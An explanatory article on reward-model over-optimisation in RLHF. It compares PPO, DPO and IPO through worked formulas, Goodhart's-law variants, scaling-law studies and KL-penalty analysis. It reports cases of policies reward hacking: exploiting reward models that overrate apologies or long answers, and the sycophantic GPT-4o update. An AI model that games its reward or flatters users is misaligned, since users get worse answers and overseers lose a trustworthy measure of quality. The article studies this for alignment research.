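# Over-optimisation of learned reward models: how PPO and IPO compare in avoiding it

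## What are reward models, PPO and IPO?

Chatbot developers usually start with a language model that predicts the next piece of text, then train it further on human judgements of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so with enough optimisation the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the language model exploits flaws in the reward model.

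Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the early large RLHF systems. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a later method from Google DeepMind, trains on human comparisons without a reward model. It is hard to settle whether one avoids over-optimisation better than the other, because PPO is a procedure for maximising whatever reward it receives, while IPO defines its own objective and a loss function for it.

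### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for tips for a first date the next day, when he and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. The post is the prompt, x, and a summary of it is a response, y. A language model gives every possible response a probability, π(y|x), and in this role it is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

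The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The team trained a pretrained model to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, using a filtered set of 123,169 posts, with about 5% held back for validation. For the beach post, the resulting model wrote that the author was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days before, and asked what to bring and do. The summary is decent but leaves out that this is his first date. The supervised model later serves as the reference policy that further training must stay close to.

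Next, a labeller reads the post with two summaries and picks the better one. Suppose the labeller picks the rival summary, which does mention the first date. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one preference pair, and the team released 64,832 of these pairs. The labels are noisy, and even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

The third stage trains a reward model on the pairs, and the fourth uses PPO to adjust the policy to score well on it. The final model's summary of the beach post mentions the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. Over the whole test, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size, the figure was 43%.

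Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method previously used for summaries to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The PPO prompts had no human labels. A trained reward model can score any response to any prompt, which makes it useful but also risky, because nobody checks most of those scores.

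### How comparisons become scores

A labeller says only which of two responses is better. To get from there to a score for each response, RLHF normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It says that the probability of preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

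The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%, so if the summary with the first date scores 2 points higher than the one without, about 88 in 100 labellers should choose it. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so we can learn differences in reward from comparisons, but not its absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Stiennon and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

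The reward model itself is usually a copy of the supervised model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training minimises a logistic loss over the preference pairs, where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the other:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and training adjusts the scores to remove them.

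Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unseen labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers in the training group. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would. They still ranked more than a quarter of pairs the wrong way round, even on responses much like those they were trained on.

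### The objective

Policy optimisation has two aims that pull against each other: a high reward, and closeness to the reference policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a 50% probability. The divergence is zero if training leaves the policy unchanged. If training moves it to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats. At 99% A and 1% B, it is 0.64 nats.

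Real responses contain many tokens, and the divergence adds up across them, so the figures get much larger. Drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward (a method called best-of-n) gives a divergence of about 6 nats. One of the policies that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-trained reached 250 nats.

The standard objective puts the two aims together:

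$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β controls how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the reference. If A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 0 and β is 1, the 90/10 policy scores 1.8 − 0.37 = 1.43 and the 99/1 policy scores 1.98 − 0.64 = 1.34, so the more cautious policy is better. If β is 0.1, the 99/1 policy is better, scoring 1.92 against 1.76.

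According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added it explicitly to limit over-optimisation. How far such a penalty can do so depends on how wrong the reward model is and where.

### PPO, DPO and IPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several small updates on those samples. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability too much in one round. In RLHF, the samples are newly generated responses, and the reward model supplies the reward.

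Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a logistic loss much like the reward model's can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling during training. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy under this loss is also the best under the objective above.

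In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO can overfit its pairs so much that the KL penalty stops having any effect, and proposed IPO to fix this. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and replaces the reward with the probability that a response is preferred, but keeps a KL penalty (their paper writes τ for β). In practice, it uses a squared loss that moves the policy towards a fixed, limited margin between the two responses in each pair.

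| | PPO in RLHF | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | yes | no | no |
| Trains on | fresh responses from the current policy | a fixed set of preference pairs | usually a fixed set of preference pairs |
| What it maximises | reward minus KL penalty | the same, if Bradley-Terry holds | probability of being preferred, minus KL penalty |

An ordinary PPO run and an ordinary IPO run therefore differ in their objective, in whether they use a reward model, and in whether they train on newly sampled responses. Comparing them changes all three at once, but researchers can also vary these differences separately. For example, they can apply IPO's loss to newly sampled pairs. Azar and colleagues also note that a reinforcement learning algorithm could optimise IPO's objective if its reward were an estimate of the probability that a response is preferred. A result that favours IPO may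 therefore have nothing to do with IPO's loss, and the same caution applies to results that favour PPO.

### Two senses of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is straightforward to define for PPO because there are two scores to compare. The proxy reward is the learned score that training increases. The gold reward is a better measure of quality that training doesn't use. Over-optimisation is the part of training in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls.

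Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this gap experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to optimise a policy against a proxy and scored the policy with both models. The gold reward first rose along with the proxy reward, then fell. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern in summarisation with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

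Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. A model that overfits does better on its training examples and worse on new ones, as measured by the same metric. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy rewards even on new prompts, because the proxy reward itself is flawed. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, even though it had done well on offline benchmarks and test users had preferred it.

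Offline IPO has no separate proxy score to compare with quality. Over-optimisation instead appears as a fall in quality as training continues, or as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows, even though the loss function is working as intended. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used the term in this sense for DPO, IPO and a related method, while granting that reward hacking is not well defined for them. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4) preferred the model's summary to the human-written one, and looked for it to rise and then fall as the divergence increased. Over-optimisation is harder to distinguish from overfitting here than with PPO, but memorisation of repeated examples does not fully explain the decline, which often began before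 training had gone through the dataset once.

### Who keeps the score?

A comparison of PPO with IPO needs a measure of quality that neither method trained on. The proxy reward is unsuitable because PPO trains the policy to increase it, so an over-optimised policy would also score highly. IPO's own loss on held-out pairs favours IPO, and it does not measure the quality of the responses that the trained policy would now write for users.

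The obvious way to judge a model's outputs is to ask people, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they had labellers compare outputs on prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data. Most later work uses a cheaper substitute, and the choice of substitute, or even the wording of its instructions, can change which method wins. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO. People preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. GPT-4 tended to choose longer, more repetitive summaries than people like.

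A gold reward model like that of Gao and colleagues is inexpensive and consistent, but it is also learned and can make the same errors as the proxy. In a variant that Lambert describes, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. Comparing the scores reveals errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a bias that all the labellers share, such as a preference for long answers.

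Stopping both methods at the same KL divergence does not make the comparison fair either. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, and warned against using KL to compare how hard different algorithms have optimised. A policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward, or change its behaviour a great deal with a small, targeted shift. At 20 nats, one of PPO and IPO may be well past its peak quality while the other has yet to reach its own, so a fair test has to track quality throughout both training runs.

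## Why does quality fall when a learned reward is pushed too far?

A reward model is trained on responses from an earlier version of the policy, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they are good or the reward model merely overrates them. Mild optimisation mostly finds good responses, but stronger optimisation reaches kinds of response that the training data hardly covered. Scoring errors are larger there, and optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. Eventually most top-scoring responses are overrated, and a higher score no longer indicates better quality.

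*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the mechanism in similar terms. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that training the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will score the new policy's outputs correctly, because those pairs come from the old policy.

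One prompt in the experiment by Gao and colleagues was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy generated many answers, and a small proxy reward model with 12 million parameters selected the best one. Out of 10 answers, it selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it selected a muddled description of a tornado, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The proxy was the same both times, but the larger sample contained an answer that it badly overrated. The decline in gold reward is clear only in averages over many prompts, because results for single prompts are erratic. Out of 30,000 answers to this riddle, the proxy selected one about potholes, which had a higher gold reward than "A sponge".

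The flaws can be quite simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long, multi-step mathematical answer scored at the 99.8th percentile, although it was wrong and was not in the required format.

### Selecting on noise

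Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four versions of it, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Choosing responses with a high total selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward c is

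$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose both averages are zero and the two variances are equal. A response with a proxy reward of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. The expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, but half as fast.

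Because X and X + Z are jointly normal, the expected value of X given X + Z is a linear function of X + Z. Its slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. The noise is independent of X, so that covariance equals Var(X), which is positive. More noise therefore makes the slope smaller but never negative. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. Their measured gold rewards did fall, so they concluded that either the noise didn't meet these assumptions or something other than noise was involved.

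Selecting for high proxy scores can fail to improve quality when the noise in those scores has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when only responses above some proxy score are kept and the threshold keeps rising. With independent noise whose tails are as light as a normal distribution's, expected quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. If the noise has much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality falls back to the average of the unselected responses, because an extremely high score is nearly always due to a very large error.

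Independent noise can therefore make quality rise and then fall, but it can't make the selected responses worse than the original average, because a good response always needs a smaller error in its favour than a bad one to pass the threshold. If a policy ends up worse than it started, the errors must depend on what the responses are like. Heavy tails don't seem to be the usual cause either, since Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails.

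### Leaving the range where score and quality agree

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Suppose the training responses are 20 to 200 words long, and labellers usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is a good rule for those responses. The training data has no 600-word answers, so the model applies the same rule to them. A policy under strong optimisation then produces 600-word answers, and readers like them less. The reward model overrates all of these long answers, so its errors don't average out as noise would.

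The other two versions matter less for the measured curves. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that can.

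Errors do the most damage among the highest-scoring responses, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chasing the Tail*. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so a small advantage in score becomes a large advantage in probability when β is small. They considered a simplified case in which both gold and proxy rewards are ranks between 0 and 1, and the proxy puts some responses in the wrong order. Take a proxy that ranks the worse half of the responses correctly and the better half exactly backwards. Their formulas then give these values:

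| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 51% |

At first the policy improves by avoiding the worse half. After that, it concentrates on the response the proxy ranks first, which is actually of average quality. This example has no noise, and the proxy never changes. If the proxy instead ranked the worse half in reverse order and the better half correctly, strong optimisation would do no harm, because the policy would hardly ever produce the responses the proxy misjudges.

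Zhang and colleagues also tested real rewards, which came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The initial rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66% of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a better model, with ties counted as errors. The reward was therefore less reliable at the level of quality that training was meant to reach. Rubrics refined by comparing several excellent answers were more accurate on the better model's pairs, at 48 to 49%, and policies trained on the most refined rubrics improved for longer before they declined.

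### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the relationship between quality and the amount of optimisation closely enough to fit formulas to it. For the policy, they fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on the InstructGPT demonstrations. They held back a tenth of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained the smaller proxies on the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

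The preference label always went to the response with the higher gold reward, so inconsistent labellers can't explain the results. The proxies' errors came from their limited size, limited data and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy separately with PPO (without a KL penalty) and with best-of-n. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy's average was zero.

Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like a distance. The gold reward R followed a different law for each method:

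$$\text{PPO:}\quad R = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}n\text{:}\quad R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficients a and b are positive and have different values for the two methods. (In the paper they are α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A larger a means faster improvement, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the PPO law. These coefficients are illustrative, not measured. The slope of R is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero at

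$$d = e^{a/b-1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$$

The gold reward peaks at 1.79, where the KL divergence is 4.48², or about 20 nats. At 100 nats, d is 10 and the gold reward has dropped to 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 2.303) = 0.79. At about 148 nats it is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from. The proxy reward would typically still be rising.

Gao and colleagues chose both laws for their fit to the data, not because a theory predicted them. The PPO law can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. They proposed the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no equally good formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d.

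They also linked the coefficients to the kinds of Goodhart effect. They suggested that noise explains why the gold reward initially grows more slowly than the proxy reward, and that extrapolation error explains most of b. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that larger reward models had smaller values of b.

### What delays the fall

For PPO, the size of the reward model barely affected a, but b fell steadily as the model grew. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gold reward at the peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

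More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra comparisons also improved the gold reward substantially, while the repeated passes had no effect on it.

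Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*: the highest achievable gold reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They argue that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and that, if quality is normally distributed, the best of these is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. That limit is 4.2 standard deviations for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Further optimisation cannot exceed it, because the data contain no information about any other response. The KL budget should therefore grow only with log M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

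Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, but plain log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as their law. The data are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence for any particular formula. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training, so they don't justify applying the paper's budget in nats to a PPO run.

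This is because PPO and best-of-n use KL very differently. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that it is only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples. Reaching the 20 nats of the PPO example would take over a billion samples per prompt. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a wider gap between the two rewards at first but reached a higher peak gold reward.

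The warning against comparing methods by KL applies to IPO too, because the law that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO and IPO also measures distance in KL. Even within PPO, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner.

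### Collecting new feedback

If extrapolation causes the fall, new labels on the policy's latest responses should help by correcting the reward model's errors on those responses. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect labels, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy. Gao and colleagues derived from their law that, if a and b stay the same in every round and distances add up across rounds, dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by b × d × log k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at 100 nats from 0.79 to 3.56.

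In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used PPO to train a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, with proxy reward models of 70 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round began with new labels for responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed when divergence passed about 200 nats, and it turned negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and it was highest when the reward model trained on data from all the rounds combined. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

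Restarting each round from the supervised model worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round had often over-optimised already, and they did not recover when given new reward models. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that each round continues from the last and that a and b don't change. However, Wolf and colleagues ran every round well past its peak, and shorter rounds might have left the policies in better condition.

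### Language models as judges

Many newer systems get their rewards from a language model that reads the response and writes a verdict. These judges contain far more knowledge than a small reward model, but training against them can still make quality rise and then fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. A weaker judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger one graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions the decline was much larger, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

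The stronger judge has flaws too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, not make it turn downwards while the other kept rising. Yang and colleagues suspected that the decline came from generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics and which a policy can satisfy with a standard template. When they removed random criteria at each step, so that none was always worth satisfying, the decline on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18.

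A more accurate judge doesn't always give a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. They used both kinds to train creative-writing models with online DPO, which applies DPO's loss to newly sampled pairs. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak rating from the gold model. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

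The gold model in that experiment also answered immediately, which may have favoured judges of the same type. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate-answer side 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance. Larger judges had a clearer advantage, which continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

Raychev and colleagues found an exception to the earlier result on policy size. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460. More capable policies may therefore learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the comparison is by training step rather than KL divergence, so the larger policies may just have moved further with each step.

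## What does the KL penalty guarantee, and when does it fail?

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can check how well the penalty does this without training anything.

### The policy that the objective favours

For any reward r and any β above zero, the policy that maximises the penalised objective J is

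$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of π\*. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

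$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, β sets how much weight the scores carry as evidence, but the formula does not discount scores that are likely to be wrong.

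Developers can't simply compute π\*, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this in DPO by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula gives DPO its loss, which contains only the policy and the reference policy.

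By the same equation, the penalty prevents a rare response from becoming as likely as a common one unless its reward is sufficiently higher. If the reference policy produces one response 1,000 times less often than another, the rarer one needs a reward lead of β log 1,000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely. That lead is 6.9 points when β is 1, but only 0.69 points when β is 0.1.

### Three responses

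Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, with a true quality of 1. B and C are both bad, with a true quality of 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3. The reference policy produces A and B with probability 0.4995 each, and C with probability 0.001. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
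|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.723 | 0.266 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.803 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.003 | 0.854 | 5.57 | 2.71 | 0.14 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.5 the penalty works as intended. The policy shifts from B to A, and C stays rare despite its high score. At β = 0.25 the policy produces C 85% of the time and is much worse than the reference policy. C scores 2 points higher than A but is about 500 times less likely under the reference policy, so the trained policy produces the two equally often at β = 2/log 499.5, or about 0.32.

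The proxy reward gives no warning of this. Writing q for true quality and differentiating the formula with respect to 1/β gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}(r)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}(q)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(q, r)$$

with the averages, variance and covariance all taken over the optimal policy's own responses. A variance can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the expected proxy reward. Quality rises only while it correlates positively with the proxy reward among the responses that the policy now produces. In the example, the correlation reaches zero at β ≈ 0.54, where expected quality peaks at 0.81.

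The penalty does limit distance. The optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy does, so its KL divergence can't exceed its gain in proxy reward divided by β. But the penalty doesn't correct any scores. If C were a one-in-a-million response, expected quality at β = 0.25 would be 0.98 instead of 0.14. Raising C's score from 3 to about 4.3 would then be enough to make it as likely as A again. How well a given β works therefore depends on how rare the overrated responses are and how badly the reward model overrates them, and developers usually know neither. (IPO replaces scores with probabilities of being preferred, which changes how much C's lead is worth.)

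### Catastrophic Goodhart

C's score was only 3, but the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied can be far more extreme. They call a reward heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

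The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c, and let P(t) be the reference policy's probability of producing a response that scores above t. Multiply the probabilities of all those responses by the same factor, so that together they make up a share c/t of the output, and scale the rest down to make room. The boosted responses all score above t, so they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. The divergence is at most

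$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(t)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(t)}$$

With heavy tails, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty goes to zero as the threshold t rises, however large the constant c is.

If P(t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and the threshold is 1,000, the new policy produces a response above the threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.0024 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about 15 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with P(t) = e^(−t), the first change would require a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising the threshold further would not reduce it.

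Meanwhile the policy hardly changes. In the second case, 99.99% of its output has the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the divergence is close to zero. So if true quality is light-tailed, it barely improves while the proxy reward grows without limit, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. With a heavy-tailed reward like this, Z(x) is infinite and the objective has no optimum. Real models can produce only a finite number of different responses, so their rewards always have a maximum, but the result still matters if scores are heavy-tailed up to very high values.

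A light-tailed reward rules this construction out but does not guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues' result for selection above a rising threshold has a counterpart under the KL penalty. If quality is unbounded, all tails are light, and errors are independent of quality, the optimal policy's expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. The three-response example has bounded rewards, which are as light-tailed as possible, but it still fails because the whole error falls on a bad response.

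Optimisation can fail even when the proxy's errors average out at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds mean-zero normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. This proxy is unbiased everywhere, but nearly all of the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive noise, and stricter selection can't raise quality above that range.

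#### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion, were broadly light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores were also close to normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

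Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to attack language models. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out better ones. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed.

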